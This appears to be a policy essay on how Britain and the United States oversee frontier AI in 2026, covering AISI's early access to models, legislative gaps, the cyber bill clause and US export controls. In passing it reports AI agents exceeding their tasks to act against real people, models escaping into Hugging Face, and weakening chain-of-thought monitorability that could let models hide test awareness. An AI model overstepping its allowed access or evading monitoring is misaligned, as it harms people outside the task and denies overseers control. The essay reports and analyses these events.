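Testers often look for such behaviour in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Companies do the same with agents already in use, typically by having one AI model review another's reasoning and actions and stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible during AISI's pre-deployment tests. They found that many are weakening, some faster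 than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May. If a model's reasoning stops reflecting what it is doing, testers will also lose their best way of noticing that it suspects a test.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this can be risky. AISI gave AI agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed before it resumed most of its evaluations at the start of October. The institute restricted internet access more tightly, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. These precautions are sensible,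 but a more closed environment may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

### Access in the autumn of 2026

In September, while AISI was still making these repairs, it lost its early access to new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

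The companies had no dispute with AISI, but the US government had asked them to wait, and British law gave them no conflicting duty. Testing in Britain therefore depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the US government. Bradley had told CEPA that the partnership with the American government was "very robust", citing the two countries' long cooperation on intelligence. That cooperation did not prevent the interruption, but it may have kept it short.

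Ministers say they kept the access through diplomacy. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan described several weeks of work with the companies and the American government. This included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks around the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not mention any written guarantee or say what would happen if the White House made the same request again.

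Some developers may never have given AISI early access. The four companies that CEPA names are all American or, like Google DeepMind, American-owned. Its list, which may be incomplete, does not include Meta, Mistral or any Chinese developer. AISI can test a model without permission if its weights are public, as those of many Chinese models are. But it can only start after the developer has published the weights, when they can no longer be recalled.

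Consent may also affect what AISI is willing to publish. An institute that needs access to a company's future models has a reason not to publish findings that embarrass the company. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this matters, because they do not see what an evaluator leaves out. In November, Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, raised a related case with the Prime Minister, complaining that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

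Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help build up a British industry of private testing firms, advise the government on what to demand from those firms, and do more research on ways to verify claims about AI systems independently. This would give AISI useful work if its access were interrupted again, but the government would still not learn what the newest unreleased models can do, which is what AISI was set up to find out. Only legislation could replace goodwill with a right of access, and successive British governments have discussed such legislation without passing any.

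### Testing a model apart from its use

In *Under the Radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued that evaluations of a model cannot by themselves establish whether the products built on it are safe. This objection would apply even if the UK institute had guaranteed access to models. A product's safety depends heavily on who uses it, for what purpose, and what other software and people surround it. The same model might be harmless when it drafts a hospital's newsletter and dangerous when it suggests doses to a tired nurse, but a laboratory test of the model would give the same result for both. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted evaluations to be used alongside other measures, such as incident reporting and monitoring after release.

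The objection is convincing for most everyday harms. Bias in hiring, for example, depends on the applicants, the employer's instructions and whether a manager checks the results. AISI's caveats about Zero Energy also support the objection, since they mostly concern context. A security team or a different network might have changed the outcome, and the safeguards on the public version would have changed it too.

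But some risks do not depend on a product, because they arise before one exists. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not serving any customers, and a thief who steals a model's weights is not bound by its terms of use. In both cases, the important question is what the model can do without its usual restrictions, which AISI measured in December. Context still matters, but here it is the developer's own computers, security and staff. Testing the model alone reveals little about those, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument can be extended to support inspecting the company as well.

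The disagreement has narrowed since 2024. AISI has stopped working on bias, the area where its critics' argument was strongest, and CEPA reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute has since described AISI's work as "world-leading".

### The directors' letter

AISI gave its most prominent warning about the development stage in a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote the letter as the institute's directors (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government published it the next day, when Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees.

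In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which they called "recursive self-improvement". In the second, they warned that if development continues as it is, people's ability to oversee and control AI could fall behind what it can do, and serious harm might follow, though they again said they were highly uncertain. AISI also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

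These statements are cautious, and they carry weight because AISI sees more of the companies' unreleased work than almost any other public body. Outsiders cannot easily check them because they lack that access. Three days after the letter, AISI published a finding that models are becoming harder to monitor, which supports the warning about oversight. The claim that AI is accelerating its own development depends more on what the companies know and choose to share.

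Burnham responded with four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage the risks; and AI should be a force for good. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined.

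Placing independent experts permanently inside the companies would go well beyond AISI's present access, which companies grant one model at a time. The experts could observe a model during training and internal use, and see some of the surroundings that a test of the model alone leaves out. Burnham offered the idea as a starting point for international talks during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, but for now companies can refuse to let the experts in.

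## Britain's attempts to legislate, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than two years later, Britain still has no such law. The government has instead proposed adding a narrower power over AI companies to a cybersecurity bill.

### A promise without a bill

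The new government repeated the promise more cautiously in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the developers of the most powerful models, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that November that he planned to legislate within the following year. The law would have made the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turned the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Developers would have had a duty to let the institute test their models, and ministers would have found it harder to influence what the institute published. The plan was still modest, because the companies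 had chosen their own danger thresholds. Making their promises binding would have required testing without setting a standard for a model to meet.

The bill did not appear. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers wanted a larger bill that would also deal with AI companies' use of copyrighted work. A minister confirmed in the House of Lords in July that the government was now considering a wider bill, according to Westminster Brief, a site that publishes parliamentary debates. A consultation was supposed to come first. The larger bill was bound to be harder to pass, since it tied safety rules for a few developers to a bitter dispute between the technology industry and musicians, authors and publishers.

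In November 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a peer asked the government to commit at least to some principles, since it would not say what legislation it was planning. Three months later, Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, complained that ministers had published neither a draft law nor a consultation paper. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Holmes (2026) traced this reluctance to legislate back to 2016, through governments of both main parties.

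Holmes reintroduced his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in March 2025. It would have created an AI Authority, made thorough testing one of the principles for businesses that develop or use AI, and required ministers to oblige those businesses, through regulations, to let accredited outsiders audit their systems. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and this one lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in spring 2026.

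The next King's Speech, in May 2026, brought a regulating for growth bill instead. A minister told the Lords in June that it would create "sandboxing" powers to let businesses try out new products in a controlled environment. The minister also said the government believed most AI systems should be regulated where they are used (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). The word "most" left room for the exception for frontier models that the manifesto had promised. But when peers asked about AI legislation again on 16 July, the minister mentioned only the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the growth bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

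### A new government and a summer of incidents

Andy Burnham's government took over that month and immediately disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Peers asked an urgent question about the future of AI policy and funding (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

The break-in at Hugging Face in July made the question more pressing. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and how confident the government was in the companies' own tests. The letter also dealt with a conflict of interest at ARIA, a public research funder.

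Three days later the minister gave Parliament an account of the summer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself, in which agents left alone for hours or days had taken serious actions that nobody intended. He also cited an AISI finding from May that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is a little more than fivefold in a year:

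2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

A complicated bill can spend about a year in Parliament, so detailed rules written for the models available when it was drafted may be out of date by the time legislators vote on them.

Ministers had not decided how to regulate AI. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

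Burnham was more definite abroad, telling the United Nations General Assembly in September that Britain would be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

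On 12 October the government finally mentioned domestic legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The legislation he had in mind was the cybersecurity bill already before the Lords. He also told the companies not to release any system whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no power to make them comply.

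### The clause in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, updates the rules that protect the computer systems of essential services. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the bill toughens the rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill as introduced also lets regulators designate critical suppliers, meaning firms whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service.

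Such a bill covers AI developers as suppliers. If a hospital or an electricity company relies on a model, a fault in the model can cause a fault in the service. In his statement of 12 October, Narayan said the government was considering a way to identify and report near misses, measures to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigation of AI incidents so that others could learn from them. He wanted the regime to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks.

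The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Its stated purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, was to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The powers are wider than that purpose. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the new clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. In principle, this would give Britain the power AISI has always lacked, to test a model without its developer's agreement.

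Telecompaper reported that the government would consult the industry and then make secondary legislation. Ministers write these rules under an act of Parliament, and members can usually only accept or reject them as a whole. Ministers can also update them without a new act, which is useful for a technology that changes quickly. But this approach means that Parliament is being asked to approve a power before it knows how ministers will use it, and that developers would probably face few new duties on the day the bill became law.

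The regulations will have to settle whether inspectors may examine only the product that a hospital or power company uses or everything its supplier is working on. A power limited to the product would not have let officials examine the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which no hospital was using. If the power covers the whole company, a developer that sells any model to an essential service could have its unreleased models inspected too. It still would not cover developers that sell nothing to essential services in Britain.

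Sanctions raise a similar difficulty. The bill as introduced set maximum fines for the most serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could therefore owe up to £800 million. But if a company with no offices or assets in Britain refused to show officials a model that it keeps in California, collecting the fine would be slow and might fail.

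The government may have more leverage over developers' customers. In August the news service MLex summarised other proposed changes to the bill, which would let ministers order essential services to stop using technology from companies they considered a national security risk. Such an order would take effect in Britain without the supplier's cooperation. It would be a clumsy response to a developer that refused a test, because an essential service such as a hospital would lose its software. But the threat of losing British customers may persuade a foreign company more than a fine would.

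MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to 'hostile states' face UK block* (2026) also described a much stricter proposal, which would require regulated AI services to prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. Taken literally, this would rule out the best general-purpose models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest practice network in every run with its safeguards off, and no developer can prove that users will never get around the safeguards. Neither Narayan's statement nor the Cabinet Office's announcement in October repeated the proposal.

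The bill had not become law by the start of December. On 30 November, three days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the Prime Minister's Office announced another amendment, committing the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. The Commons will also have to agree to any changes the Lords have made. Burnham accepted that the bill did not fully address the wider challenges of AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

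### An emergency shutdown power

The October clause is mainly a power to gather information, whereas in September a group of peers had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and protect national security (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The peers' call was not a government proposal.

An AI system attacking a hospital's network may do its damage in minutes, before anyone could obtain a court order or negotiate with the developer. A minister with emergency powers could order a data centre in Britain to cut off the computers running the system and settle legal responsibility afterwards. The case for creating such a power in advance is strong, particularly since the bill already covers data centres.

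The power would be less effective at the development stage, because British ministers cannot switch off a training run in Texas. They could block British customers' access to an American model, but this would protect Britain only from harm that comes through those customers. A stolen model, or one whose weights are public, may be running on thousands of machines in several countries. An order to shut down a widely used model would also stop the services that depend on it. This is one reason Kelly's article pairs the kill switch with advice to British firms to rely less on foreign technology.

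To use an emergency power, ministers would also have to know about the danger in time. The company is normally the first to see a model get out of its test environment, and British law does not specifically require it to report this. Without a reporting duty, ministers might find out from the press when it is too late to act.

### Ten gaps in British law

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on 13 October. It first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

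The cross-party committee published its first report on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's expertise but finds that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It identifies ten gaps:

1. The law does not define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No public body has a statutory power to get access to models.
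3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on internal deployment, training and containment are insufficient.
5. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government has no power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate means of redress, and the rules on liability are inadequate too.
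10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The second gap is that AISI has no statutory right to early access to new models, which it temporarily lost in September after the White House asked companies to stop cooperating. Such a right would have given the companies a legal reason to continue, though they might still have obeyed the government that could do them more harm. The law would also need to specify what counts as access. AISI's test on its practice network was informative because OpenAI had let it use the models without their safeguards against cyber misuse. If a company gave officials only the public version a day before launch, it could claim to have complied, but the officials would learn much less.

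The committee calls for containment that the state can enforce during training and internal deployment. Developers currently decide how to contain their models. OpenAI now keeps its research models off the internet, but it adopted this precaution after its own models had got out, and it could drop it without breaking any British law. A legal duty would need inspectors who can examine a company's computers and procedures as well as the model, and it would have to apply where the training takes place. The committee acknowledges that firms in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. A British rule on training would therefore apply fully to work done in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's in London, and only indirectly to the rest.

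A country can more easily demand evidence before release, because a foreign company that wants British customers has to enter the British market. Deciding what evidence would be sufficient is harder. The committee's summary uses the phrase "safety-proof evidence", which would be very demanding if read strictly. AISI's directors warned in their letter that nobody can yet reliably show that today's safety methods are good enough for much stronger models (reported in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). If they are right, a developer with a much more capable model could not supply proof, however careful it had been. Parliament would have to accept less than proof or accept that the rule would sometimes keep such models out of Britain. A workable rule might require a reasoned safety argument that an independent body could reject, but this would also depend on filling the committee's first and third gaps.

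The power to stop is for cases where that body and the company disagree. *Guardrails for growth* points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company assessments differ. The report's summary describes the missing power as one to restrict or halt deployment. A law worded that way might not cover training and internal use unless the controls on internal work also included a power to halt them. That gap could matter greatly for a model whose main danger is that it helps build its successors.

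Some of the other gaps concern how the state would learn of failures. Mandatory incident reports would reveal failures that testing had missed, and protected whistleblowers could reveal failures that a company had not reported. The committee's inquiry got much of its most worrying evidence from former employees. Another gap is irreversible release, which chiefly means publishing a model's weights, as Chinese developers increasingly do. A power to halt deployment is almost useless once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, so any safeguard must be in place before release.

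The committee does not think a single law would be enough and suggests that five approaches may be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty is the most ambitious of the domestic measures. British employers already have a similar duty to their workers under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which does not list every dangerous machine. A general duty on developers would cover risks that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the law. Its weakness is that developers may not know what it requires until a court decides, possibly after the harm has happened.

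The October amendment to the cyber bill would cover only part of the list. It could give officials access to some models and more information about incidents. It does not set an acceptable level of risk, and nothing in the government's account of it suggests that developers would have to show a model was safe before release.

### International principles first

By convention the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027. The closest thing to a reply so far came on 30 November, when Burnham set out his four principles to the Liaison Committee. Byrne told him they echoed many of the principles in *Guardrails for growth*.

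They overlap, especially on incident reporting and outside verification. But the committee wanted legal powers, while Burnham offered a basis for discussion. In the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said that "we need to be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene". He did not say whether "we" meant the developers or the state, or what law would authorise the state to intervene.

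When asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further. Business Quarter reports that he hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards earlier. It also reports that the government has no timetable for a bill. Ten days before, the government had replied to a separate report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had called in September for comprehensive AI legislation with duties proportionate to risk. In its reply, the government stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, as earlier governments had done.

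There is a reasonable argument for this order. Most of the companies are foreign, and a shared standard would bind more of them than a British act could. It would also spare developers from conflicting sets of rules. But the G20 usually works by consensus, and it includes the United States, whose president had said in September that he would resist such attempts. Waiting also looks risky because, as Self reports, AISI's directors ended their letter by warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI progress "may only become available once it is already under way". If Britain begins to draft a law only after a summit in late 2027, the law will probably not take effect before 2029.

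### Whether a law would cost Britain early access

The main objection to legislating alone is that Britain depends on AI companies more than they depend on Britain. AISI has access to unreleased models because developers allow it. If Parliament made this access compulsory, backed by fines, the companies might give AISI only what the law required, launch their models late in Britain or not launch them there at all. The government would then have a legal right to test models, but it would have less to test than before. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew.

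No leading AI developer is British-owned, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and employs many of its researchers there, so a British law could reach that work directly. Moving the work abroad would be expensive and would lose staff. The objection that a British law would have little reach is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The European Union offers a partial test, since it has binding rules for general-purpose models and Britain does not. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has reportedly put the share of AI releases that companies delayed or withheld at 7% in the UK and 11% in the EU. If these figures are right, the four-point difference is a real disadvantage for Europeans, but companies have plainly not abandoned the European market. The British figure also shows that a country can miss out on some releases without any law on frontier AI.

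Safety rules may not have caused even those four. In 2024 Apple held back several AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text, and Axios reported that the company's real concern was the use of Europeans' data for training. Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, where data protection law is almost the same, because it found British regulators more predictable. This suggests that uncertainty about how officials will apply a law can deter a company as much as the law itself. The cyber bill's new clause gives broad discretion and leaves details to be settled later, so it may worry developers more than a longer, stricter text would.

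The figures are also less reassuring for Britain than they look. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company that accepts costly rules to keep its European customers may not do the same for British ones. The figures also concern releases to customers, whereas AISI needs access before release. A company could launch every product in Britain on time and still refuse to show AISI an unreleased model.

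The best evidence about early access is that AISI lost it in September, when Britain had no frontier AI law, so leaving the companies unregulated had not protected the arrangement. But this does not show that a law would be harmless. An American government willing to interrupt access during its own reviews might well do so again, and for longer, in retaliation for British rules it disliked.

*Guardrails for growth* bases its answer on the same weakness, that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. The committee also argues that a government answerable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. It still wants Britain to protect and strengthen AISI's voluntary arrangements and its ability to recruit talented staff, and it expects expertise in testing to give the country influence over how AI develops. On this view, the statutory power is a minimum for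 when companies refuse to cooperate, and AISI would keep asking for more than the law entitles it to. Companies would have a reason to agree as long as AISI keeps finding flaws they have missed, as it did in GPT-5.

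## The United States: voluntary testing and the use of export controls

The US government also needs developers' consent to test frontier models, and its testing body, like Britain's, has no statutory basis. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to force two models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a release at officials' request.

### From safety institute to standards center

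The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that does not regulate companies. President Biden's executive order obliged developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. This duty ended with the order in January 2025, and the government then had to rely on what companies had agreed to share.

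The institute had signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

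In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", as Britain's institute had done four months earlier, and national security became CAISI's main focus. CAISI then renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

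CAISI added those three companies on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how CAISI tests models before public release, assesses them again afterwards and does related research. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified environments. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of advanced models that were still unreleased.

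The announcement names none of these models and gives no results. CAISI does publish some evaluations, such as one in 2025 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. But outsiders know much less about its tests of unreleased American models than about the British AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI disclosed the success rate, the cost and its own configuration error. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good or whether companies act on them.

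NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to do about a finding. Like its British counterpart, CAISI can only make requests. It cannot demand a model, require a safeguard, postpone a release or fine a developer that stops cooperating.

### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had planned the signing for late May and invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the May draft and the final order as nearly identical. However, the draft would have asked AI companies to submit models up to 90 days before public release, and the final order cut this to 30 after the industry objected that a long review would slow its products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive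 Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government networks and essential services, including through a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 3 covers frontier models and gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

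Its first clause, 3(a), covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies must develop a classified set of benchmarks and choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the federal cybersecurity agency. This avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because the NSA measures the dangerous ability itself. But a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would not be covered if it was poor at hacking. Developers also can't calculate in advance whether a model will be covered, which they can do when the threshold is based on training compute. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's result without learning the threshold.

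The NSA is an unsurprising choice because few organisations know as much about breaking into computers. It also spies on foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do so. The Congressional Research Service expects the review to give agencies time to examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses. An agency that wants to use a model's abilities may not be neutral in judging when others should get the model. The order does not mention CAISI, although the Commerce Department had already made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. Commerce takes part through the director of NIST, whom the lead agencies need only consult.

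Under the voluntary framework in clause 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. This window suits a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which went only to partners, but it does not cover internal deployment. Because "up to" sets a maximum, a company that offers three days has done what the order asks. The order does not say what happens if the tests go badly.

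Clause 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the clause rules out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI, but that the same section creates the government benchmark a mandatory system would need.

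The clause establishes only that section 3 does not create a licence. It does not stop agencies from restricting a model under another law, and section 5(a) expressly preserves their existing powers. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

### Eighteen days of export controls

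American export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of the items it controls. It can also notify a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular item now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without public consultation.

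Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class technology for general use, on 9 June. Three days later Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them.

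The rule applied only to foreigners, but in effect it became a recall. An online service cannot quickly establish the nationality of all its customers, so Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to be sure of complying (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, gives two grounds for the export controls: concern about emerging technologies essential to national security, and a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way to get around the model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official gave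 the administration's side, saying that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the government's concerns about Fable 5 and that its conduct had destroyed trust.

The legal basis was doubtful. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. That section provides for several departments to identify such technologies together. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the controls had not undergone an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global (2026)). A court might have asked how the government had then identified the models as a technology the section covers.

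An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises a different problem. Customers of an AI service receive only the model's output, not the model. They have at most potential access to output the model has not yet written, and BIS has said that potential access does not count as releasing technology. BIS could in principle have put the models on its control list instead, but the entry for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. The essay concludes that the export rules are a strained fit.

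In a second letter late in June, sooner than a lawsuit would have been resolved, Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick had decided that the safeguards against diversion (the technology reaching the wrong people) were adequate. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also quotes the letter as stating that Anthropic "has committed to work with the U.S. government" on protocols, standards and releases for the models. The letter gives no details. This commitment is hard to call voluntary in the sense that the 2023 White House pledges were, because Anthropic made it while the government was blocking its best products.

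Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he attributed this to a new evaluation of the diversion risks. Anthropic restored access the next day, after adding more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

If those safeguards fixed a serious flaw, the controls achieved something that CAISI could not have done with its agreements. The public cannot check this, because the government never said what was wrong with Fable 5 or what standard the repaired version met. The controls also cut off customers who had begun to depend on the model. A test before 9 June might have found the same jailbreak without that disruption.

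### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After it showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, officials asked it to start smaller. The company therefore launched a limited preview for a few trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that going along with it was the best way to reach a wider release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

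The delay lasted twelve days, less than half the maximum period in the executive order, and resulted from a request alone. The order's framework did not exist yet, and no agency had announced a threshold that GPT-5.6 could have crossed. As far as is publicly known, Commerce had not sent OpenAI an export letter.

### The argument about de facto licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal journal Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) describes what the administration has built as a de facto licensing system. In such a system, no law requires permission to release a model, but the government can in practice prevent the release. Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his full case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

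Conner accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the steps add up to one. The government now uses the classified threshold to set the standard a model has to meet. It helps decide who gets the model early, and with GPT-5.6 it also decided when everyone else could have it. Companies go along because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. On this view, the export controls are a standing threat behind every later request, and a programme isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse.

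Some on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author called the order an involuntary preapproval system when Trump signed it, and treats the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), described the framework as voluntary but told developers to consider whether their release schedules should leave room for the government's 30 days.

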